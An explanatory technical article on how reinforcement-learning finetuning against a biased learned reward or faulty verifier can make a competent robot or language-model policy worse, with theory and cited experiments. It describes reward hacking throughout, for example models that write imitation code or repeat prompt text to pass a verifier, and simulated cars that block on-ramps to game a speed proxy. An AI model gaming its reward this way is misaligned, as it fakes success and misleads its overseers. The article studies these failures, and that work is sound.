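# Capability regression when a competent policy is finetuned against a biased learned reward

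## What it means for finetuning to make a good policy worse

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. A policy is the model that maps what a system observes (a prompt, a camera image) to what it does. Each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models and robots rarely apply this process to an untrained policy. They first train the policy to imitate good examples, then finetune it (train it further) with reinforcement learning. The policy usually improves, but sometimes it ends up worse at its task than it was before finetuning. This is called capability regression. The risk is greatest when the score comes from a second trained model that makes mistakes of its own.

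Suppose a robot arm puts cups on a shelf and succeeds in 80 of every 100 attempts. To improve it, its developers finetune it overnight on its own attempts, scored by a success detector, a model that takes the last camera image of each attempt and outputs pass or fail. From the camera's position, a cup held in front of the shelf looks much like a cup standing on it, so the detector passes the few failed attempts that end that way. By morning, the detector passes 95 of every 100 attempts, but a count by hand shows that only 60 put the cup on the shelf.

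The initial policy is the one that controlled the arm in the evening. The true reward is whether the cup is on the shelf, which is the outcome the developers want, measured independently of the detector. The detector is a learned reward, a trained model that scores behaviour in place of the true reward. It gives a false positive when it passes a cup in mid-air and a false negative when it fails a cup on the shelf. The initial success rate of 80% is the least realistic part of the story. Experiments that finetune robots against a learned reward often begin with policies that succeed in 20% of attempts or fewer, which leaves little room for finetuning to make them worse.

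### Why anyone trains against a learned reward

The alternatives to a learned reward take a lot of work. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker et al., 2026) describes two for robots: people label every attempt by hand, or engineers write a reward function and tune it through long trial and error, which makes it complex and brittle. Labelling by hand would mean judging thousands of attempts, since a single simulated training run in *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) took 5,040.

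*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a further weakness of hand-written rewards. Success is hard to define formally in many applications, such as a helpful household robot, and a reward given only for success may come too rarely for the policy to learn from. Designers therefore add rewards for signs of progress, and the policy may then pursue those signs instead of the goal. With a learned reward, people first judge a limited set of examples, and a model trained on their judgements scores everything after that.

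### The training loop

In online finetuning the policy trains on behaviour that it produces itself during training. One round goes as follows.

1. The current policy makes a batch of attempts.
2. The learned reward scores them. If nobody checks the true outcome, this is the only place where information about success enters the loop.
3. The algorithm turns scores into advantages. An advantage estimates how much better an action was than what the policy would ordinarily achieve from the same situation. Many algorithms get the "ordinarily" from a critic, a separate model that predicts future reward from a state or an action.
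4. The update raises the probability of actions with positive advantages and lowers the probability of actions with negative ones.
5. The changed policy makes the next batch.

The last step lets a small error grow. When a scoring mistake favours some behaviour, that behaviour becomes more common in the next batch, so the same mistake affects more attempts.

Methods that adjust the policy directly in this way are called policy gradient methods. Scores vary a great deal from one attempt to the next, and Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that this variance can slow learning. Subtracting the critic's prediction removes some of this variance. A method with both a policy (the actor) and a critic is called an actor-critic method. Several robotics papers, including *CriticHack*, use "critic" for the learned reward, but here it always means the model that predicts future reward.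 The learned reward scores what has already happened, so it can be wrong when the critic is right, and vice versa.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method that limits the size of each update. It divides an action's new probability by its old one. Once that ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in the direction indicated by the advantage, moving it further does not improve the objective. The limit applies to each update separately, so many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started. To keep the policy close to its starting point, developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy's distribution of behaviour has moved from the initial policy's. It is zero when the two behave identically, and it grows as the trained policy becomes more likely to do things the initial policy would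 seldom have done. The penalty depends only on this distance, so it is the same for a move towards better behaviour as for an equally large move towards worse behaviour.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, does without the critic. The policy makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm compares them with one another. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give the formula for the advantage of attempt $i$:

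$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu(r)}{\sigma(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its score and $\mu(r)$ and $\sigma(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Suppose the robot arm makes five attempts, four good and one bad, and the detector passes the bad one and fails one of the good ones. The scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Every attempt that passed gets an advantage of +0.5, including the cup in mid-air. The good attempt that failed gets −2. Added up, the four real successes come to −0.5 and the one real failure to +0.5, so this group pushes the policy the wrong way. Competence makes the problem sharper, because when nearly everything passes, a single wrong rejection weighs heavily.

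### Regression and its look-alikes

A policy regresses when finetuning lowers its true performance. If $S_0$ is the initial policy's true success rate and $S_L$ is the rate after finetuning against the learned reward, regression means $S_L < S_0$. This definition does not depend on the learned reward's scores, and applying it requires measuring $S_0$. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, evaluates the supervised starting model in every setting for the same reason. Bad behaviour after training may have been created by reinforcement learning, or it may be a weakness of the supervised model that reinforcement learning failed to correct.

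Overoptimization means continuing to train after the true reward starts to fall, while the learned reward still rises. If finetuning raises a policy's true success rate from 40% to 70% and then lowers it to 55%, the policy has overoptimized because it is worse than at its peak, but it has not regressed because it is still better than before finetuning.

More often, a flawed reward yields a smaller gain than a correct one would. Lee and colleagues finetuned a policy on a physical arm to pick up a toy monkey and put it on a towel. The policy began at 5% success. It reached 75% when a person scored the attempts and 50% with their own learned reward, RoboReward 8B. With Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as the scorer, it reached 10%, which is one more success in 20 trials than at the start. That is 65 points below the result with human scoring, but still no worse than the original policy. In *Robometer*,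 Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) report similar results from a physical arm that began at 20% success on each of two tasks. Training on the scores of a smaller RoboReward model raised it to 55% on one task and left it at 20% on the other.

The most dramatic plots come from policies that fail to learn from scratch. In a simulated nut-assembly task, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows the predicted reward rising through training while the policy never achieves true success. *SOLE-R1* (2026) plots perceived success against true success for each finished policy, and with GPT-5 and Gemini models as scorers, many policies have high predicted progress but near-zero true success. These results show that a learned reward can be badly wrong and that a policy will learn to exploit its errors, but they cannot show a policy losing a skill, because these policies had no skill at the start.

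The hardest look-alike to classify is a rise in average success that hides a rise in one kind of failure. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer, a learned reward built by Liang and colleagues. Success rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of attempts in which the arm failed at the task and opened a different drawer also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose to 31.1% and wrong-drawer failures barely changed, ending at 15.7%. By the definition above, the policy trained on Robometer did not regress, but that conclusion depends on a true reward that counts opening the wrong drawer as no worse than doing nothing. If opening the wrong drawer does as much harm as opening the right one does good, the 10.2-point rise in success and the 10.9-point rise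 in wrong-drawer failures roughly cancel. If it does more harm than that, the policy got worse.

### Three causes that look the same on a success curve

In the story of the cups, the policy gets worse because training reinforces false positives. How much these errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on faulty automatic checkers, separates random from systematic errors. Suppose a checker passes incorrect answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones at a rate $\rho^-$, regardless of anything else about the answer. Correct answers then score higher on average by $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, so the training signal is weaker but still favours them as long as the two rates add up to less than one. A systematic error depends on some property of the behaviour, and the policy can learn to produce that property. Egashira and colleagues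 planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic answers. Their language models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with a faultless checker. When the checker also passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off below 90% but still rose, so this was not a regression. When the word was "python", the models did regress. Their accuracy fell to nearly zero because they began writing imitation code and making up its output.

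The critic can also misdirect training when every reward is correct. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, 2025) trained a language model on mathematics problems with a rule-based check of the final answer, and its accuracy on competition problems fell as soon as training began. They had started the critic as a copy of a reward model, a common practice. The reward model had learned to score only finished answers, so it gave low values to unfinished ones. This made the advantages of early words too high, and the model wrote shorter and shorter answers, losing the long reasoning that the problems require. A critic that underestimates all values can do similar damage. *Cal-QL* (2023) describes how actions worse than the policy's usual ones then look like improvements because they earn more than the critic predicted.

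A policy can forget skills during finetuning even when no score or forecast is wrong, because the same parameters produce its behaviour in every situation, and training on some situations changes what it does in others. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide a task into states close to its start and states far from it. For example, a robot may already be able to pick up and place objects but not open drawers. If its new task puts the object in a closed drawer, at first it practises only at the drawer, and by the time it can open one, it has lost much of its skill at handling the object inside.

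On a plot of success against training time, each of these causes can appear as the same falling line. The terms used for these drops add to the confusion. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that success in a simulated kitchen fell to nearly 0% when online finetuning began. They call a drop "unlearning" if the policy may recover and "forgetting" if recovery is nearly impossible, yet they trace the damage to the critic's estimates. One cause can also lead to another. False positives can draw a policy into situations for which the critic has no sound estimate, and a policy that starts failing at the first stage of a task stops practising the later ones.

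Telling the possible causes of the damage apart requires a second experiment that changes only one component. To test the role of the learned reward, researchers replace it with the true reward and repeat the training with the same initial policy, algorithm and budget. Luo and colleagues did this using the simulator's record of task completion as the true reward. If the damage disappears, the learned reward was necessary for it.

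Researchers can test whether the critic causes the regression by repairing or removing it. Yuan and colleagues held the policy fixed and trained the critic on its answers before finetuning began, and that step alone raised the final competition score from 5.6% to 29.4%. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 35.8% in the same setting. Zhou and colleagues use a lighter version of critic pretraining, in which the unchanged initial policy first collects 5,000 steps of fresh experience for the critic to learn from.

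Detecting forgetting requires testing the old skill directly. Wołczyk and colleagues did this in the dungeon game NetHack by starting episodes where an expert program had first entered later levels. A policy that scores badly only because it dies early should still play well from there, but one that has forgotten the skill will not.

Replacing the learned reward with the true reward is the most common of these controls and the easiest to over-interpret. It changes which situations the policy visits as well as how each attempt is scored. If a drop in performance disappears under the true reward, false positives may therefore have caused the drop indirectly, through their effect on the critic or because the policy stopped practising some skills.

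## Theory: when selecting for a flawed reward lowers true performance

False positives can make a good policy worse even if nothing else goes wrong. Suppose that training always finds the best possible trade-off between the learned reward and the KL penalty. This idealized case has an exact solution and rules out critic errors and forgetting, so any fall in true performance comes from the learned reward alone.

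### How training reweights behaviour

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces behaviour $y$, which may be a written answer or a robot's whole attempt at a task. The learned reward gives that behaviour the score $r(y)$. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the initial policy. When $\beta$ is small, the policy can move far for a small gain in score, so $1/\beta$ measures the strength of optimization.

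An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models from people's preferences, derives the solution in a few lines. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained policy's behaviour, of $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$. The objective is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

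The values in the last denominator do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective equals $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

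In other words, training multiplies each behaviour's initial probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. A behaviour that the initial policy never produces keeps a probability of zero. Real algorithms only approximate this solution. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, expect PPO to come close when it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

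Sometimes the penalty keeps each update close to the previous policy instead of the initial one. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that one such update of size $\eta$ multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is the advantage. If the scores stay fixed and the advantage is the score minus an average, $k$ updates have the same effect as a single optimization with $1/\beta=k\eta$, so many small updates add up to strong optimization.

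### Weak and strong optimization

When $1/\beta$ is small, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1+r/\beta$. The share $p(c)$ of attempts that end in outcome $c$ then changes from its initial value $p_0(c)$ to about

$$p(c)\approx p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r\mid c]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right]$$

An outcome becomes more common when its mean score exceeds the population mean, the average score across everything the initial policy does. False positives can therefore become more common even if they don't outscore successes. If most attempts fail and score near zero, the population mean is low, and both successes and false positives become more common while other failures become rarer. Luo and colleagues use this rule to explain why their drawer-opening policy got better at its task but also opened the wrong drawer more often.

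Strong optimization depends on the highest scores instead of the means. As $1/\beta$ rises, the exponential gives more and more weight to the top of the range, until the policy produces only the highest-scoring behaviour in its repertoire. Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula that covers both cases. If a share $p$ of the initial policy's behaviour has some property, training changes that share by

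$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over behaviour with the property and $m_0$ is the average over the rest. A few responses with extremely high scores can dominate $m_1$. A property whose mean score is below average may therefore shrink under weak optimization and grow under strong optimization.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny when the initial policy almost always behaves one way, so Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge is nearly immune to the effect. Stronger optimization can overcome this protection, because the gap between $m_1$ and $m_0$ can grow exponentially with $1/\beta$ while $p(1-p)$ stays fixed.

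Shapira and colleagues tested the direction of the change on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled several responses to each prompt from another model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts where it scored higher and fell on the others. This matches the rule, although picking the best of several responses does not train the model.

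### A worked example

In an invented example, a competent policy succeeds in 80% of its attempts, and the learned reward gives each success 0.8. Another 5% are false positives, which are failures that score 1.0, and the remaining 15% are plain failures that score 0. A weak policy also has 5% false positives, but only 10% successes and 85% plain failures.

At $1/\beta=5$, training multiplies the probability of a success by $e^4\approx54.6$, of a false positive by $e^5\approx148.4$ and of a plain failure by 1, before normalization. For the competent policy, this gives weights of 43.7, 7.4 and 0.15, so successes make up 85% of the total. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

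| Strength of optimization, $1/\beta$ | Competent policy: mean learned reward | Competent policy: true success | Weak policy: true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 0.69 | 80% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 89% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 85% | 40% |
| 6.9 | 0.84 | 80% | 33% |
| 14.5 | 0.91 | 47% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 23% | 4% |

The competent policy improves at first because training removes its plain failures. After about 2.5, few remain, and false positives start to displace successes. Between 2.5 and 6.9, the policy has overoptimized without regressing. Beyond 6.9, it performs worse than before training, and by 20 it succeeds in 23% of attempts. The learned reward rises throughout. The weak policy goes through the same stages but does not fall below its starting point until about 14.5.

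The crossing point, where success returns to its initial level, has a simple approximate formula. Success is back at its starting share when the total $Z$ equals the factor applied to successes. Let $p_s$, $p_f$ and $p_o$ be the initial shares of successes, false positives and other failures, and let $r_s$, $r_f$ and $r_o$ be their scores. Dividing both sides by $e^{r_s/\beta}$ gives

$$p_s+p_f\,e^{(r_f-r_s)/\beta}+p_o\,e^{-(r_s-r_o)/\beta}=1$$

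By the time the policy reaches this point, plain failures have almost vanished and the third term is negligible. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\approx\frac{\ln\left((1-p_s)/p_f\right)}{r_f-r_s}$$

For the competent policy this is $\ln 4/0.2\approx6.9$, and for the weak one $\ln 18/0.2\approx14.5$.

### What starting competence changes

With the same share of false positives, a more competent policy regresses sooner. It has fewer plain failures to remove, so it gains less before false positives begin to replace successes.

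But the formula depends on competence only through the proportion of failures that are false positives, which is one in four for the competent policy and one in eighteen for the weak one. If a quarter of the weak policy's failures were false positives, it would also cross at about 6.9. A more competent policy therefore crosses sooner only if its earlier training removed other failures faster than false positives. That seems likely for a robot arm that has learned to grasp reliably and now fails mostly at the last step, but confirming it would require inspecting the failures.

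Competence has a second effect, on how far the policy has to move. At the crossing point, the share of successes is unchanged and nearly all failures have become false positives, so the KL divergence from the initial policy is about

$$(1-p_s)\ln\frac{1-p_s}{p_f}$$

This distance is 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the competent policy and 2.6 nats for the weak one. Even if a quarter of the weak policy's failures were false positives, its distance would be 1.25 nats. A limit on KL divergence that suits one policy can therefore make another worse. If training maximizes the learned reward within a limit of 1 nat, the weak policy improves from 10% to 39%, while the competent one falls from 80% to 47%.

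The crossing also depends on the score gap between successes and false positives. If both scored 0.8, there would be no crossing, and the competent policy's success would level off at 80/85, or 94%. A pass/fail detector also gives both the same score, but it can still do harm even if it passes every real success, because a policy chooses actions and chance helps decide their outcomes. The formula should therefore use the average score of each way of acting.

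Suppose the robot arm that puts cups on a shelf tries to place the cup in 95 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 80 of them. In the other five, it stops with the cup in front of the shelf, which the detector always counts as a success. Trying to place the cup then scores 0.84 on average, while stopping in front of the shelf scores 1. Unless the arm also learns to place cups more reliably, training makes stopping more common from the first update, and true success falls without rising first.

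### Random errors under GRPO

The reweighting formula gives the end point of training. Rad and colleagues model the path under GRPO, for a checker whose mistakes are random. In their simplest version, a language model gives either a correct or an incorrect answer to a prompt. The checker passes correct answers at a fixed true-positive rate (TPR) and incorrect ones at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR). The difference between the two rates is Youden's index:

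$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$$

A perfect checker has $J=1$, and one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often has $J=0$. The quantity $J$ equals $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, the factor by which random errors weaken the training signal.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma$, so the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of incorrect ones by $J/\sigma$. In the five robot attempts used earlier to explain GRPO, $J$ was −0.25 because the detector passed three of the four good attempts and the only bad one. This made the gap negative, which is why that group pushed the policy in the wrong direction.

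If $p$ is the share of incorrect answers and $\eta$ is the learning rate, Rad and colleagues find that

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ appears because GRPO learns by comparing the two kinds of answer, so it needs both. The other appears because the same change in the model's log-odds changes a probability less when it is close to 0 or 1.

Everything else in the equation is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction:

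- If $J>0$, the share of incorrect answers falls towards zero. Errors slow learning down but do not change where it ends.
- If $J=0$, training pushes the policy in no particular direction.
- If $J<0$, the share of incorrect answers rises towards one.

The policy's starting competence does not affect whether training improves or degrades it. A given checker either improves both a policy that is right 10% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time, or degrades both. A KL penalty stops the policy before it reaches either extreme but does not change the direction. When the checker is worse than chance ($J<0$), the model predicts that the share of incorrect answers will settle above its initial level, however strong the penalty.

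Rad and colleagues tested the theoretical model by finetuning a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran the tests for each program, then randomly flipped some of the results to set $J$. They used no KL penalty and ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates. Before finetuning, Qwen solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. Accuracy rose to 20.8% with correct scores and 18.6% with $J=0.7$, but barely changed with $J=0$, ending at 13.4%. At $J=-0.1$, where the checker passed 60% of wrong programs and 50% of right ones, accuracy fell to 0.16%.

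The results fit the predicted direction better than the predicted speed. The equation implies that the drift at $J=-0.1$ should be at most about a third as fast as at $J=0.3$. Yet accuracy fell by 12.6 points at $J=-0.1$ and rose by only 1.8 or 3.2 points in the two settings with $J=0.3$. Something else probably contributed to the drop. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote longer answers, which exceeded the length limit and scored zero even when they might have been right. They tested only one negative value of $J$, on a model that was already weak.

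In the two settings with $J=0.3$, accuracy reached 16.0% when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs and made no other mistakes, but only 14.6% when it passed 70% of incorrect ones. The equation predicts this order for a model that is usually wrong, because false positives then add most of the variation to the scores. For a model that is right 90% of the time, it predicts that false negatives slow learning more, because $J/\sigma$ is about 0.7 with only false negatives and 1.8 with only false positives.

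### When the errors follow a pattern

In this model every incorrect answer has the same chance of passing, so changing how the policy fails doesn't increase its expected reward. If the reward's errors are systematic, some kinds of failure pass more often than others. Training then makes those kinds more common among the failures, which raises the average false-positive rate.

If we treat the scores in the worked example as pass rates, successes pass 80% of the time, false positives always pass, and plain failures never pass. One in four of the competent policy's initial failures is a false positive, so the false-positive rate starts at 25% and $J$ starts at 0.55, which looks safe. The false-positive rate rises as training removes plain failures. It reaches 80% at $1/\beta\approx2.5$, where $J$ is zero and true success peaks. By the crossing point, nearly every remaining failure passes and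 $J$ is about −0.2.

Rad and colleagues allow the rates to drift during training, in which case the equation gives only the direction of learning at that moment. They advise developers to estimate $J$ early. If the errors are systematic, an early estimate reflects the initial policy's failures and may not hold for later ones. Experiments with planted errors, such as the checker that passed any answer containing "python", test this case directly.

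### When a correlated reward is safe

A learned reward usually agrees fairly well with the true reward on the behaviour used to develop it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their theory on this agreement in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a substitute reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations a reference policy encounters and the actions it takes. They define reward hacking as a case where a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy is the initial policy, reward hacking in this sense is the same as regression.

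Their main theorem limits how bad the outcome can be. Let $c$ be the correlation, and let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the changes in average true reward and average proxy reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{c}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of how often the trained policy does something to how often the reference policy does it, averaged over the trained policy's behaviour, minus 1. The theorem applies only if the reference policy sometimes does each thing the trained policy does.

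The policy has improved whenever the right-hand side is positive. In the worked example, the correlation for the competent policy is 0.75. At $1/\beta=2.5$, the theorem guarantees a gain of about 6 percentage points, and the actual gain is 9. The guaranteed gain shrinks to zero at $1/\beta=6.9$, exactly where success returns to its starting level. The bound is unusually tight because the example has only three outcomes.

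When the right-hand side is negative, the theorem cannot rule out a fall in true performance, but it does not predict one. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any correlation below 1, there are tasks where some policy improves on both rewards but no policy gives a positive bound.

In their experiments, though, optimizing the proxy without a penalty produced policies worse than the reference. The table shows median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

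| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, chi-squared penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

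In the traffic task, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward is for short journeys. The optimized cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation between the two rewards, measured on ordinary driving, did not predict this failure.

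Only the language-model task used a learned proxy. The proxy was a small reward model, and a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The figures with a penalty are also optimistic, since they come from the best of several penalty strengths.

The chi-squared penalty penalizes behaviour that was very rare under the reference policy much more heavily than the usual KL penalty does. Outside the language-model task, it also compares the situations the two policies reach and the actions they take there, whereas the usual penalty compares only the actions they choose in a given situation. Giving slightly less insulin at every step is a small change in actions, but it can take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement. The two comparisons are equivalent for a language model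 that answers a single prompt, but they can differ greatly for a robot that acts over hundreds of steps, so a small KL divergence between the robot's action choices under the two policies is weaker evidence of safety.

### Low error and high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on held-out examples. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) argues that low error in training does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap in true reward between a policy and the best policy available. Luo and colleagues cite the paper to make the same point about visual rewards for robots.

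Low error gives little protection because the share of false positives enters the crossing formula through a logarithm. Suppose false positives make up 0.1% of the competent policy's attempts instead of 5%, with plain failures making up the difference. A test of the initial policy's behaviour would then find, on average, one false positive per thousand attempts. This fiftyfold reduction only moves the crossing point from 6.9 to 26.5.

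The claim by Fluri and colleagues is about regret, which is how far a policy's true performance falls short of optimal. High regret after training implies a fall in performance only when it exceeds the initial policy's regret. A nearly optimal policy starts with very little regret, so high regret after training means it has regressed.

### Extreme errors in the score

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error. They study the case where the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $x$.

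A policy can exploit such errors while hardly changing. It can raise the total probability of all behaviour scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of these behaviours scores at least $t$, so this adds roughly $c$ or more to the mean score. With a heavy tail, the KL divergence from the initial policy shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. The policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high mean learned reward with almost no KL penalty. If the true reward has no heavy tail, its mean stays close to the initial policy's level, because the policy behaves almost as before.

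Such a policy earns enormous scores but fails to improve on its starting performance. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Whether training finds them depends on the algorithm, and Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence will more likely grow as well, which leaves room for real improvement. They also prove that if the error has a light tail and is independent of a true reward with no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit.

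Tests for heavy tails in two open reward models for language found mostly light ones. One of the models was also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. To produce the best of these 1% of the time, a language model would need about 13 nats of KL divergence, and its mean reward would rise by only about 0.02.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that true reward falls in other experiments, even though reward models seem to have light tails, because the errors depend on the true reward. Behaviour with a large positive error may tend to be bad. False positives are a clear case, since the high score is an error because the attempt failed. A success detector whose scores lie between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy-tailed error, yet the competent policy in the worked example still fell from 80% to 23% when trained against such a detector.

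## Experiments on language models with faulty verifiers

Mathematics and programming problems allow a direct test of the theory because a program can check each answer exactly. A program or model that marks answers right or wrong is called a verifier. The experimenter adds a chosen error to the verifier, trains the policy on the faulty scores, and uses the correct verifier to measure true accuracy throughout training. A second run with correct scores serves as the control. The faulty verifier plays the same role in training as a learned reward, although it is not itself learned.

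### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

Egashira and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on adding and subtracting three to six decimal numbers, such as 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133. Neither model had yet been trained to follow instructions. Training ran for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, and each step used 64 new questions with four attempts at each. The researchers then tested the models on 500 fresh questions. The table shows the share of attempts that were correct.

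| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
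| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. Near misses and "Certainly" produced a plateau, where accuracy rose but levelled off well below the accuracy reached with a correct verifier. "Python" caused a collapse, which they define as any eventual fall in true accuracy, even if it stays above its starting level. In the table, only the "python" runs ended below their starting accuracy and so count as regressions. The same pattern appeared with two other training algorithms, with three random seeds, and in a 32-billion-parameter model.

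The starting scores depend on the sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model picks each word. The table uses a temperature of 1, as in training. At 0.6, the untrained Qwen model gets 53.3% right and OLMo 28.3%. Much of Qwen's apparent gain may therefore come from less random output rather than new skill, but the "Certainly" runs still end above these higher starting scores.

After training with the verifier that passed answers within 10%, OLMo's accuracy per attempt more than tripled, but the model regressed on another measure. It solved 70.4% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts, down from 75.8% before training.

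The two keywords had different effects because the models added "Certainly" to their answers and still did the arithmetic, but with "python" they wrote imitation code instead. Once every attempt contained "Certainly", every attempt passed, all the advantages were zero, and learning stopped. At the start of training with "python", working out the sum passed about one time in five, while the code always passed. This gave the models an incentive to write the code, just as the robot arm in the earlier example had an incentive to stop with the cup in front of the shelf.

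### Why the initial error rate did not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity called conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of attempts that contain a trigger $t$, and let $A^*_i$ be the advantage that attempt $i$ would receive from a correct verifier. Then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A^*_i$$

A positive value means attempts containing the trigger tend to be better than other attempts at the same question. To test whether this value predicts the outcome, the researchers collected three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's initial answers. For each of about 60 phrases, they trained a separate model with a verifier that passed any answer containing that phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

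| Phrase that always passes | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The first two phrases are part of correct working, so rewarding them produced a plateau. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt's instructions, which the model learned to repeat instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but the model learned to answer correctly without it.

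Frequency matters because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If attempts are independent, a phrase that occurs in 12.8% of attempts will appear in about 42% of groups of four, and one that occurs in 5.9% will appear in about 22%. In the remaining groups, only correct answers earn a reward. A rare trigger therefore has less influence while the model is learning the task, and if it tends to occur in wrong answers, it may disappear before the model learns to exploit it.

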